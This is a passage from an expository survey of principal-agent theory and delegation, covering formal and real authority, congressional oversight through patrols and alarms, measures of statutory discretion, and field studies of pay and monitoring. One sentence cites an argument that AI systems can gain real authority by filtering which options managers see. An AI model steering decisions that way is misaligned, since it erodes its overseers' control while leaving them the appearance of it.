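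The ally principle assumes that the agent already has expertise. Suppose instead that the agency must make an effort to learn T, equivalent to a policy loss of 0.07. With a cap of 0.8, learning T would reduce its policy loss by only 0.062, so it remains uninformed. It chooses 0.7 every time and the legislature loses 0.123, which is worse than deciding alone. A cap of 0.86 makes learning just worthwhile, and the legislature's loss drops to 0.030 because the extra discretion does far less harm than the agency's ignorance did.

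The legislature does better with this biased agency than with an ally that wants exactly T but cares only half as much about the result. Learning T is worth 0.042 to the ally even under full delegation, so the ally stays ignorant and the legislature loses 0.083.

Asking for advice can make this problem worse. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a case in which the principal ignores the agent's recommendations, so the agent has no reason to learn anything, and the principal is therefore right to ignore him. Delegation avoids this. But Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that advice can work better than delegation if the expert also chooses what to learn about. An expert with full control studies whatever serves his own aims, while one who has to persuade the principal knows that she will discount self-serving information, so in some cases he learns things that are equally useful to both.

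A principal may also want an agent with different aims because she cannot trust herself. Once workers and firms have set wages expecting low inflation, a government can gain from unexpected inflation. But people foresee this, so the country gets higher inflation without the benefit. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about stable prices than society does, since one whose aims were closer to the government's would face the same temptation.

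Other exceptions arise because a government agency consists of many people. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* presents a model in which hierarchy alone undermines the ally principle. Suppose, for example, that policy ends up halfway between what the head of an agency wants and what the staff want. If the staff lean 0.2 too high, the legislature should appoint a head who leans 0.2 too low. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that opposing biases can also be useful in advice. For some levels of disagreement, taking advice can work better than delegating if a senior official filters a junior's reports to the minister and leans the other way.

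An agency can also get more discretion because it is badly run. In Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, a law sets upper and lower bounds on what officials may do, but officials cannot carry out their intentions exactly, and legislators punish breaches without knowing whether they were deliberate. Officials in a badly run agency may break the law even when they try to obey it, so they have less reason to try. The legislature then has to give them more discretion, or it may decide the law is not worth passing.

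Even without these complications, the principle is less reliable when T can take only a few values. In Jia's two-policy example, agents with biases of 0.05 and 0.2 both serve the principal perfectly. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that, at intermediate levels of bias, a slightly less biased agent can be worse for the principal. Large differences in bias between agents are therefore a better guide to whom to trust than small ones.

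### Formal and real authority

The cap limits an agent who is certain to know more than the principal. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) instead let both the principal and the agent investigate, and either may learn nothing. They ask how much the right to overrule the agent is worth to a principal who is often uninformed.

In their model the two must choose one project from several that look identical at first, and some of these would be disastrous. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Say her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 80 to her on average. If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed. When only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since she expects to gain 80 and might pick a disaster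 by herself. Her average gain is

100E + 80(1 − E)e

In that second case she has formal authority and he has real authority. If she gives him the right to decide, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and takes her suggestion when only she is. Her average gain becomes

80e + 100(1 − e)E

The agent decides how hard to investigate. Suppose his favourite option is worth 1 to him, the principal's favourite is worth 0.2 to him, and effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2. If she can overrule him, his knowledge is useful to him only when she is uninformed, so he chooses e = 1 − E. If she can't, he chooses e = 1 − 0.2E, which is higher. The table leaves out the burden of the principal's own investigation.

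| Principal informed | Agent informed, if she keeps the right | She approves his proposal | Her gain if she keeps the right | Her gain if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% of the time | 74.8 | 78.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 36% of the time | 68.8 | 76.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 1% of the time | 90.8 | 81.8 |

A principal who is informed only 10 percent of the time approves nearly nine out of ten of the projects that go ahead. She is worse off when informed 40 percent of the time than at 10 percent, because she overrules the agent often enough to discourage him but still needs him. In both cases, she does better to give up the right to decide. At 90 percent she should keep that right, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that firms keep control of decisions in the areas they know best.

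More checking therefore makes this agent work less, whereas in the earlier models of pay, inspection discouraged shirking. Aghion and Tirole explain that inspection works when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In their model, nobody knows beforehand which project is right, and the principal's investigation replaces the agent's.

Delegating isn't always better for the principal, even when she knows little. With these effort costs, she would never gain by giving up the right to decide if each side's favourite option were worth the same fraction to the other. The case for delegating is strongest when she trusts the agent's choices and he has good reason to dislike hers. Aghion and Tirole add that companies tend to let division managers handle purchasing and short-term investment, which matter mainly to the division, but keep advertising and bargaining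 with unions at headquarters. They offer this as casual support for the theory and say that only more thorough studies could confirm or refute it.

The same model explains why a boss may lose real authority while keeping formal authority. She may supervise too many people, or a decision may be too urgent for her to look into it. Her subordinates may also withhold information that would help her investigate, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule them. But an uninformed principal can still have some power if the agent can prove what a project is worth and some of the projects he might propose would harm her. She can then refuse to approve any project until he shows her evidence that it isn't one of the harmful ones.

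The principal can also let the agent act without prior approval and step in afterwards. Since stopping a project already under way is costly, she will intervene only when the loss is large, which preserves much of the agent's initiative. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president or replacing a company's managers after a takeover.

Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that AI systems can gain real authority in the same way by choosing which options managers see, even if managers keep the final sign-off. Aghion and Tirole's case for giving up the right to overrule is harder to extend to software, because it depends on the agent investigating less when he expects to be overruled.

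## Studies of how legislatures delegate to government agencies

The formal models predict that a legislature will grant an agency more discretion when the two want similar things and when the subject is hard for outsiders to judge. Political scientists have tested both predictions against American laws. They also disagreed on the more basic question of whether Congress controls its agencies at all.

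In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi accused Congress of abandoning its job. He thought that early regulatory laws, such as the one creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, had given agencies clear instructions, but that later laws were so open-ended that agencies ended up serving whichever organised groups pressed them hardest. According to Epstein and O'Halloran's *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), most scholars until the late 1970s agreed that Congress mattered less than the courts and interest groups. These scholars' main evidence was that Congress rarely used its most obvious powers, which were to cut an agency's budget, rewrite its mandate or reject nominees to run it.

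### Why rare punishment proves little

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that rare punishment can't show whether Congress controls an agency, because it fits both perfect control and none. This problem is known as observational equivalence. Congress won't punish an agency if it has no control over it, but it also won't need to if the agency knows that Congress will punish it for straying and therefore doesn't stray.

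One way around the problem is to check whether the agent's conduct changed after the principal's wishes did. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) did this for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Weingast and Moran had made their case to general readers a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. The commission had become notorious for suing the country's largest oil companies and cereal makers and for trying to restrict television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators denounced it in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations.

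According to Weingast and Moran, the commission had been doing what its overseers wanted. Most of the rules that drew criticism had begun in Congress or with its encouragement, and as late as 1977 legislators were complaining that the commission moved too slowly. Then, after the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

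Their statistical test covers 1964 to 1976, before the break. When the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

This counts against the idea of an agency that ignores politics, but it doesn't establish who controlled the agency. Terry Moe attacked the study in 1987, and Wikisum's *Moe*, an old set of student notes on his article, summarises his objection. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the commission's patronage staff and turned it into an activist body. Congress accepted the changes, though many members disliked losing the jobs they had been handing out. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection may also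 have influenced the senators, the president and the commission at the same time. Thirteen years of cases from one agency are not enough to separate these explanations.

Even if Weingast and Moran are right, the commission followed a subcommittee, whose members could want something quite different from Congress as a whole. Weingast and Moran concluded that the committee system was the real problem, and that reforms tying agencies more closely to their committees could make it worse.

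### Police patrols and fire alarms

Weingast and Moran did not explain how a few hundred busy legislators could know enough to make their threats believable. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an answer in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), based on the difference between inspecting an agency (police patrols) and waiting for complaints (fire alarms).

Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a university lecture on McCubbins and Schwartz's article, describes how legislators oversee agencies through patrols and alarms. On patrol, legislators read documents, commission scientific studies, send people into the field and hold hearings. To set up an alarm, they give citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help in organising. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected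 will prefer alarms. The work and expense of monitoring then fall on other people, and legislators spend their time on complaints that voters care about and will credit them for solving. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes, adds that alarms suit vaguely worded laws, because legislators may not be able to recognise a violation until somebody complains.

An alarm can deter an agency if Congress responds to it often enough. Suppose an agency gains 8 by departing from what Congress wants and loses 40 if Congress punishes it. If legislators inspect one decision in twenty and catch every departure they inspect, the agency's expected loss from departing is 2 (0.05 × 40), which is less than its gain, so it departs. If the affected firms complain about half of the departures and Congress acts on half of those complaints, the expected loss is 10 (0.5 × 0.5 × 40) and the agency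 complies. But if Congress acts on only one complaint in five, the expected loss falls to 4 and the agency departs again.

### When to believe a complaint

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, dropped the assumption, made in the figures above, that people complain only when something is wrong. They argue that a legislature that can still reject an agency's proposals has abdicated only if it cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. To tell them apart, it can investigate, but that uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. It can also ask the agency, which may hide what it knows, or listen to outsiders, who have their own interests and may lie. In a companion article, *Learning from Oversight* (1994), they criticise one side of the old dispute for assuming that experts would mislead legislators, and the other for assuming that oversight would stop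 them.

In the model in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994), a legislature can have three reasons to believe a group's complaint. The group may have given something up to make the complaint, it may face a penalty for lying, such as a damaged reputation, or the legislature may know that the group shares its aims.

A numerical example shows how the cost of complaining can make complaints informative. Strictness again runs from 0 to 1. Current policy is at 0.2 and the legislature wants 0.5. The agency proposes a new rule that will turn out to mean either 0.4 or 0.9, and only insiders can tell which. The legislature wants to accept the rule if it means 0.4 and reject it if it means 0.9. An industry group with inside knowledge wants 0.1. If complaining is free, the group will complain in both cases, so the legislature learns nothing. Suppose instead that a complaint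 costs the group as much as a policy change of 0.4. The group would gain only 0.2 by blocking the milder rule but 0.7 by blocking the stricter one, so it complains only about the stricter one. The legislature can then reject the rule if the group complains and accept it otherwise.

This complicates the advice to make alarms easy to use. The group would object to everything again if the cost of complaining fell below 0.2, and would never object if it rose above 0.7.

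Bawn also thinks that Lupia and McCubbins illustrated their model with the wrong kind of group, one whose wishes lie between those of Congress and the agency. In regulation, she argues, the groups are usually more extreme than either, because legislators and agencies have to balance polluters against the people who suffer from pollution. Congress also tends to know what such groups want, and is less likely to be unsure about the Sierra Club's views on air quality than about the exact effects of current policy.

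Complaints can also distort an agency's decisions even when they are all honest. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review research by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. People complain when an agency refuses them something but not when it gives them too much, just as students dispute low grades but not high ones. Cameron and Gordon also describe a problem in the courts, where a judge can dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court stops paying attention. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue more generally that regulation will be biased and inconsistent if the signals reaching politicians are crude compared with the problems the agency handles.

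### Control through procedure

Legislators can also restrict an agency before it acts. In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that elected officials, who have little time for monitoring, control agencies through administrative procedures as well as oversight. A law can specify whom an agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and who may appeal. Bawn notes that Congress can use such rules to give easier access to the groups it wants to help.

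Procedures matter because Congress often cannot reverse an agency's decision. Suppose the House wants a policy of 0.3, the Senate 0.5 and the president 0.7, and they agree on a law that aims at 0.5. An agency that wants 0.9 can set the policy at 0.7. Both chambers would want to move it back, but the president would veto the change. Political scientists call the agency's shift away from the law's aim bureaucratic drift.

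Epstein and O'Halloran add that Congress can write tighter limits on agencies into the law. If it had set the legal limit for benzene in workplace air at one part per million, the labour secretary would have had almost no choice, because the courts would have struck down any other figure. Congress would not have needed a new coalition. But a figure in a statute is hard to change when the scientific evidence changes.

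Military base closings, described in Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), show how elaborate the rules can become. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any base could close, and no base closed for the next twelve years. By 1988 many legislators wanted the savings but struggled to agree on which bases to close. Any member with a base on the list could warn the others that theirs might be next, as Susan Molinari did in 1990 to save a naval base on Staten Island. The Democratic majority didn't trust the Defense Department to choose either. Two years after Congress passed a base-closing law in 1988, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed closures that would have put over 99 percent of the job losses in Democratic districts.

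Congress therefore gave the choice to an independent commission. The defense secretary had to accept or reject its list as a whole. An accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 45 working days, and the president could veto that resolution. The first list closed 86 bases and reorganised 54 others. Congress used nearly the same procedure three more times by 1995, for estimated total savings of $5.6 billion a year.

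These rules restrained Congress as much as the Defense Department, which solved the problem of a principal who cannot trust herself to leave a decision alone. They didn't produce the best possible list of closures, though. Fort Monroe in Virginia was left off because each closure had to pay for itself within six years, and unexploded shells from the Civil War would have made the clean-up too expensive.

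Agencies can also use procedures for their own purposes. Rachel Potter argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that principals create procedures and agencies adapt to them. An agency has the advantage of moving first. For instance, it can choose when to publish a proposed rule and how long to accept comments, which affects how much opposition the rule meets.

### Counting discretion in 257 laws

Epstein and O'Halloran also tried to measure how much discretion Congress grants. They started from a list of important American laws compiled by the political scientist David Mayhew and extended it to cover 1947 to 1992. After they dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws with too little documentation, 257 laws remained.

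For each law, they counted the major provisions in the summary published by *Congressional Quarterly*, which reports on Congress. They then calculated the share of these provisions that gave the executive branch some discretion, which they called the delegation ratio, r. The average law had 45 major provisions, about 11 or 12 of which gave it discretion.

Next they checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint. These included expiry dates, spending limits, reporting duties, compulsory consultation, public hearings, appeals and special procedures for making rules. If k is the share of the fourteen kinds that a law contains, its discretion score is

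d = r − rk = r(1 − k)

Suppose a law has 40 provisions, 12 of which delegate authority, and includes seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint. Its delegation ratio is 12/40, or 0.3. Because the law includes half of the kinds of constraint, its discretion score is half that ratio, or 0.15.

| | Average over 257 laws |
|---|---|
| Delegation ratio (r) | 28.4% |
| Share of the fourteen constraints (k) | 31.0% |
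| Discretion (d) | 18.3% |

The article's table lists the 31 percent as the final constraint ratio, but the formula multiplies it by r before subtracting it. Without that multiplication, the average law would have negative discretion.

The formula is crude because it gives every provision the same weight, so the power to design a form counts as much as the power to set a national air standard. It also records whether a kind of constraint is present but doesn't measure how strict it is. Still, the scores vary in sensible ways. Twenty-five laws granted no discretion, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, with 71 major provisions, and several increases in Social Security and the minimum wage. Only nine scored above 0.5, including the 1958 law that created NASA and the 1966 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

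The constraints offer some support for McCubbins and Schwartz. Only 7 percent of the laws provided for outside review of the agency, such as an audit, while 26 percent let the people affected appeal. But congressional committees can hold hearings even when a law doesn't mention them, so these figures understate how much patrolling goes on.

Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress delegates selectively. If legislators delegated only to avoid hard choices, they would be unlikely to write tax and minimum wage laws in such detail. The averages also help explain Lowi's alarm, since discretion was high in the 1960s, when he was writing. It then declined, mostly because Congress added constraints while delegating about as much as before.

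The argument about hard choices is less convincing than the averages. Epstein and O'Halloran explain that Congress keeps tax policy because tax breaks win the gratitude of well-organised groups, and delegates subjects such as airline safety because they bring blame for disasters and little credit for success. Critics of delegation had long said something close to this, and a legislature that keeps the credit and passes on the blame would produce much the same pattern.

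### What predicts more or less discretion

*Delegating Powers* compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise and exposes the process to deals between committee members. Leaving the details to an agency risks losing control, because the agency may have different aims. The theory therefore predicts that Congress will delegate more when its own process works badly and less when the executive branch is hostile.

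The results fit the ally principle. Under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers, discretion was about 4 percentage points lower. That is more than a fifth of the average score, but small compared with the variation between laws, which had a standard deviation of 16 points. Epstein and O'Halloran also used a finer measure, the opposition's lead in seats. Discretion was about 1.7 points lower when that lead was 10 percentage points larger.

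Laws gave agencies more discretion when they came from committees whose members differed from the rest of their party on a liberal-conservative scale. One line in the article mistakenly gives the opposite prediction, but the article's results and the book's *Conclusion* both support this one. The reasoning is that the full chamber trusts such a committee less and would rather leave the details to an agency. The agriculture committee, for example, was full of members from farming districts, and its laws gave the executive branch considerable authority. Similarly, in trade policy, industries largely wrote the rates in the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, and four years later Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half.

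This finding is in tension with Weingast and Moran's, because if an agency obeys its committee, delegating to the agency is a poor way to escape the committee's influence. Both findings could hold if presidents have enough say over appointments to make agencies less responsive to committees, but neither study tests that directly.

Discretion also rose with complexity, which Epstein and O'Halloran measured mainly by how many hearings a committee held. The number of hearings is the weakest of their measures, since a committee may also hold many hearings because a subject is popular or bitterly disputed. They found a similar result using the breadth of a committee's responsibilities, but that measure overlaps considerably with the number of hearings.

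In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan estimated how much discretion laws gave agencies by counting the words in them. A longer law usually contains more instructions and leaves the agency less discretion, and most of the text they examined dealt with policy, not procedure. They compared laws on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, across the states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. Their main addition to the theory was legislative capacity, meaning the skill and time needed to write detailed laws. A legislature with few resources may write a vague law even when it distrusts the people who will carry it out. In the American states, conflict between the legislature and the governor led to longer laws mainly where legislators were well paid, which Huber and Shipan took as a sign of a professional legislature.

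Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower applied the same idea to Congress over time. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), they found that presidents facing a hostile Congress issued fewer executive orders only after Congress had built up its staff and committees in the 1940s. Their book *Checks in the Balance* (2021) argues more broadly that a legislature needs its own resources to restrain an executive. Epstein and O'Halloran's finding about divided government may therefore not hold for a legislature with few staff, because their data begin in 1947, just after Congress reorganised itself and expanded its staff.

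### Several principals and weak incentives

Besides criticizing the trade commission study, Moe made the broader complaint that the theory showed how Congress could control agencies without showing that it does. Legislators who care about re-election will act on an alarm only when voters are paying attention. Their tools for controlling agencies also work less well than they seem to. If an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget will make it enforce the law even less. New legislation is hard to pass, and the president chooses the people who run the agency.

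McCubbins and Schwartz could answer that legislators sensibly save time by ignoring complaints that no voter cares about. But they would then have to concede that agencies are free to depart from what legislators want on issues the public isn't following. Moe asks how much freedom this gives agencies, and the fire alarm model doesn't provide an estimate.

He also objected to treating Congress as a single principal. An agency answers to committees, the full chambers and the White House, among others. Having several principals can weaken oversight even when they all want the same thing. Suppose an investigation would cost 6 and be worth 4 to each of three committees. Its total value would be 12, but no committee will pay for it alone, and each may wait for the others. Disagreement creates further problems, since one committee may punish an agency for moving too fast while another wants it to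 hurry.

In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability* (2015), Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc point to overseers who have the power to demand answers from agents but fail to use it. They call this forum drift, where a forum is any body that can hold an agent to account. Principal-agent theory leads researchers to expect instead that agents will evade scrutiny and principals will pursue them. Some agencies even volunteer reports that their overseers barely read. An agency may volunteer reports to protect its reputation, while an overseer may gain little from going through technical documents. The same failure by overseers can leave complaints about automated systems unanswered for years.

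Forum drift is compatible with a broader principal-agent theory, since a parliamentary committee is itself the agent of voters and can neglect its work like any other agent. But it matters for anyone designing controls, because better information may not fix it. In the earlier figures, the alarm stopped working when Congress acted on one complaint in five, although firms complained as often as before, so giving those firms more information would not have helped much.

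### When accountability makes conduct worse

More oversight can also do harm if the overseer rewards the wrong behaviour. A regulator who approves a dangerous medicine faces complaints from victims and hearings in the Senate, but if he delays a good one, the patients it would have saved may never find out. Even a well-meaning regulator will therefore delay too much, and heavier punishment for visible mistakes will make him delay longer. Legal scholars call this over-accountability. It can happen without laziness or bad faith from anyone, because the overseer sees some errors more clearly than others.

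Cameron and Gordon cite models in which voters can see what a politician does but won't know for years whether it worked. The politician may then choose a popular policy over one she knows is better. Voters can be better off knowing less about her actions, as long as they can still see the results.

*Drive and Wave*, a study of the Los Angeles police, suggests that the effect can be large, although the overseers there were not legislators. It covers the period after the Rampart scandal, which involved misconduct in an anti-gang unit. Formal oversight of officers increased in 1998 and fell in late 2002. The ratio of arrests to crimes dropped by 40 percent when oversight increased and returned to its old level when oversight fell. Arrests for drugs and prostitution dropped by almost half. There was no such change in arrests by the county sheriff's department, which was not part of the reforms,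 even in neighbouring areas.

The title refers to the officers' practice of driving past trouble and waving. An officer who makes no arrest gives nobody a reason to file a complaint. Officers may never have been justified in making some of the arrests they stopped making, so the decline in arrests alone doesn't measure the harm. The timing of the decline and the comparison with the sheriff's department make a general change in crime or policing an unlikely explanation.

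### From the statute to the agency

Researchers who code statutes measure the authority that Congress granted in writing. Even if every hostile Congress wrote tighter laws, that would show only that legislators expected the limits to matter. Testing whether the limits worked would require comparing an agency's decisions with what Congress wanted, as Weingast and Moran tried to do with the trade commission's cases. An agency with broad powers may use them cautiously because it fears a phone call from a committee chairman, and an agency with narrow powers may stop enforcing a law it dislikes. Counting a statute's provisions or words would not detect either behavior.

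Discretion may also change who works at an agency. Magazinnik's lecture summarises a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which public pay is too low to reward expertise, so officials acquire it only in return for influence over policy. That exchange attracts only people with strong views about policy. Over time, a law that gives an agency wide discretion may produce officials who are better informed and whose goals are further from what Congress intended.

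A law's length can also mislead about how much discretion it gives an agency. Magazinnik cites Potter's example of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010. It ran to more than 2,400 pages, which by a word count would suggest very little discretion. Yet it left the Department of Health and Human Services to decide, in a rule, whether insurers had to cover contraception without charging patients.

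## Field and laboratory studies of monitoring and authority in firms

Companies often record what each employee produces, so researchers can use their records to study what agents actually do, which they can't learn from statutes. Companies sometimes change their rules while continuing to keep these records, and researchers have used such changes to test the formal models' predictions about pay and monitoring. They have used laboratory experiments to study motives that can't be learned from company records.

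### Piece rates at a car glass company

The best-known field study comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) followed 3,707 installers over 19 months in 1994 and 1995, while new managers moved them in stages from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 per window. If an installer's piece-rate earnings for the week averaged less than about $11 an hour, Safelite paid him that hourly rate instead. Many installers received this guaranteed wage.

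Output rose 20 percent, from 2.69 windows per eight-hour day under hourly pay to 3.23 under piece rates. That comparison is rough because storms and seasonal driving affect how many windows need replacing. After adjusting for month and year, Lazear put the gain at 36 percent. When he compared each installer only with himself, the gain was 20 percent. Both adjusted figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. In ordinary percentages they are about 43 and 22 percent, and the version Lazear published in 2000 gives the total gain as 44 percent.

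The difference between 43 and 22 percent comes mainly from changes in who worked there. Fast installers gain most from piece rates, so the new scheme encouraged them to stay and made staying less attractive to slower ones. Paid sick leave also fell by almost 60 percent because the people most likely to take it had left. Individual installers took about as much, on average, as they had before the change. Paying for results therefore reduced adverse selection as well as moral hazard.

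Lazear also checked whether the gain was just initial enthusiasm for the new system. He estimated that it grew from 29 percent at the start to 55 percent after a year on piece rates, although he concedes that some of this growth may again reflect slow workers leaving. The company and its staff shared the benefit, as a given installer's pay rose by almost 10 percent, about half the percentage increase in his output.

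Safelite's computers counted each installer's windows under both pay schemes, because the company had bought the system to manage its stock and shorten waiting times. The company could therefore observe output equally well before and after the switch. In terms of the linear contract, the switch raised the bonus rate without changing the noise in the output measure.

Under the multitask model, installers on piece rates should hurry and do careless work. Safelite could manage this problem because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon and the company knew who had fitted it. It could make the installer buy the new glass and refit the windscreen without pay. Safelite also assigned such repairs to randomly chosen colleagues, who did them unpaid and pressed the careless installer to improve or resign.

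Lazear's conclusion that his data "unambiguously refuted" the claim that paying people for results may reduce output is too strong for a study of one company whose output is easy to count and whose mistakes are easy to trace. The managers also decided when each area switched, so any other local improvement at the same time would look like an effect of pay. Lazear says that his results don't show that piece rates are good in general, because measuring output can cost more than it brings in. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, note that manufacturers have been abandoning piece rates for decades, which would be odd if most of them could expect Safelite's results.

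### False claims in call centres

Safelite changed pay but not monitoring, whereas Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) changed monitoring but not pay in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, their study of an American telemarketing company. The sample was 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. The employees phoned people to ask for donations to nonprofits and earned more if more people pledged money, so they could gain by reporting false pledges. To guard against this, the company called back some of the supposed donors.

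In the experiment, the company varied how many false claims it reported back to the call centres. Employees could therefore notice when cheating became safer or riskier, while the researchers still saw the false claims that the company did not report.

Economists' standard account treats employees as "rational cheaters", who cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the callers behaved that way, making more false claims when the risk of getting caught fell, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change in monitoring. Callers who thought the company was unfair or uncaring were the most likely to exploit weaker monitoring.

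Monitoring therefore had the effect the theory predicts, but only on some employees. A company that assumed every employee was a rational cheater would overestimate its losses and buy too much monitoring. The link with fair treatment is less certain than the effect of monitoring, because the researchers varied the monitoring themselves but could only ask employees about their attitudes. People who are inclined to cheat may also think badly of their employers.

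The way a company pays its workers can create a need for monitoring. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, another field experiment with calls to donors, examined more than 6,500 calls by over 80 workers to compare a fixed wage with pay that depended on how a worker did relative to others. Relative pay raised productivity, but it also caused considerable cheating, and workers sabotaged each other.

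### What managers delegate, and to whom

In these field studies, management had already defined the employees' jobs. Carrie Leana (1986, 1987) studied the earlier step, in which a manager decides what to delegate. Her subjects were supervisors at an insurance company and their subordinates, adjusters who settled claims.

Yukl and Fu (1999), in *Determinants of delegation and consultation by managers*, report her main findings. Supervisors delegated more to adjusters they considered competent, both by their own account and by an objective measure of adjusters' freedom to settle claims. Supervisors with heavy workloads also delegated more, while important decisions tended to stay with the supervisor. Agreement between supervisor and adjuster about priorities made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the ally principle.

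Yukl and Fu thought that Leana had measured shared objectives poorly, and studied delegation again among 87 managers and 396 of their subordinates in 15 organisations. Managers rated each subordinate's job knowledge and commitment to the manager's objectives. Subordinates separately reported how much the manager delegated to them. Delegation had a correlation of 0.29 with each rating, 0.27 with whether the subordinate was also a manager, and 0.19 with how long the two had worked together.

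These results only weakly support the ally principle. The quality of the working relationship was the best predictor of delegation, at 0.46, and once Yukl and Fu controlled for it, shared objectives no longer had a significant effect. One possible reason is that managers trust people who share their aims and delegate to them because of that trust. But the same subordinates described both the relationship and the delegation, so contented employees may have rated both highly. The survey also cannot show whether competence came before delegation, since people may become competent because their managers gave them difficult work.

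Yukl and Fu asked 106 managers for their reasons as well.

| Reason | Managers who called it moderately or very important |
|---|---|
| Delegate to develop subordinates' skills and confidence | 97% |
| Keep decisions that involve confidential information | 87% |
| Delegate to reduce own workload | 68% |
| Keep tasks where mistakes are highly visible | 58% |
| Keep tasks the manager can do better | 51% |
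| Keep tasks that are difficult to monitor | 39% |

The low figure for monitoring is surprising, because hidden action is the central problem in the formal models. Managers may deal with it by choosing the right person, since 95 percent said they looked for someone dependable. Nearly all of them wanted to develop their staff, which was their main reason for delegating, but they gave more weight to expertise than to a person's need to learn when they chose someone for a task.

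Competence is hard to judge. *Not very competent but connected*, which combines a field study with two laboratory studies, finds that when managers have only mixed evidence about an employee's ability, they look at the employee's connections with colleagues instead. Managers take good connections as a sign of a good reputation, so an employee of moderate ability can gain responsibility by being well connected.

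### When salespeople set prices

Marketing researchers have studied the decision to let salespeople offer discounts. A salesperson often knows what a customer would pay, while the sales manager sees only the final price. But a discount makes a sale easier, so the salesperson may offer one instead of putting in more effort.

A salesperson's incentive to discount depends largely on how the commission is calculated. Suppose a machine costs the firm $60,000 and has a list price of $100,000. A commission of 10 percent of revenue pays the salesperson $10,000 at the list price, and a $10,000 discount reduces that by only $1,000. A commission of 25 percent of the gross margin also pays $10,000 at the list price, but the same discount reduces it by $2,500. On a sale at cost, the salesperson would earn nothing from the commission on margin but $6,000 from the commission on revenue.

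Rajiv Lal's *Delegating Pricing Responsibility to the Salesforce* (1986) analysed when a firm gains from letting salespeople set prices. Delegation can be more profitable when the salesperson knows more about the customer than the manager does. If they know equally much, the firm loses nothing by setting prices centrally. The trade-off is the same as in the models of discretion, with a commission in place of a cap.

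For *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force* (2010), Frenzen and colleagues surveyed 181 German companies in industrial machinery and electrical engineering. Firms gave salespeople more control over prices when the salespeople knew more than their managers and when their effort was harder to monitor. They gave less control when the salespeople were more averse to risk. Difficulty in monitoring can favor delegation because a firm that cannot watch its salespeople has to pay them for results anyway, which gives them a reason to use their discretion well.

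Companies that delegated more also performed better, especially in uncertain markets. But an earlier survey of American medical supply wholesalers, by Stephenson, Cron and Frazier (1979), found the lowest sales and profits where salespeople had the most freedom over prices. Neither survey shows whether delegation helps or hurts performance, since firms choose their own pricing rules and a struggling firm may allow discounts because it is struggling. Delegation could also have helped the companies in the first survey and hurt the wholesalers, if the wholesalers' salespeople knew little that their managers didn't.

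### A minimum that lowers effort

In all this work, monitoring either raises effort or has no effect. But Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, reported an experiment in which control made most agents do less.

The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to a principal, who receives two points for each point given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one were imposed, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one. Each agent said how much he would give in each case.

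| Minimum | Average gift if controlled | Average gift if left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

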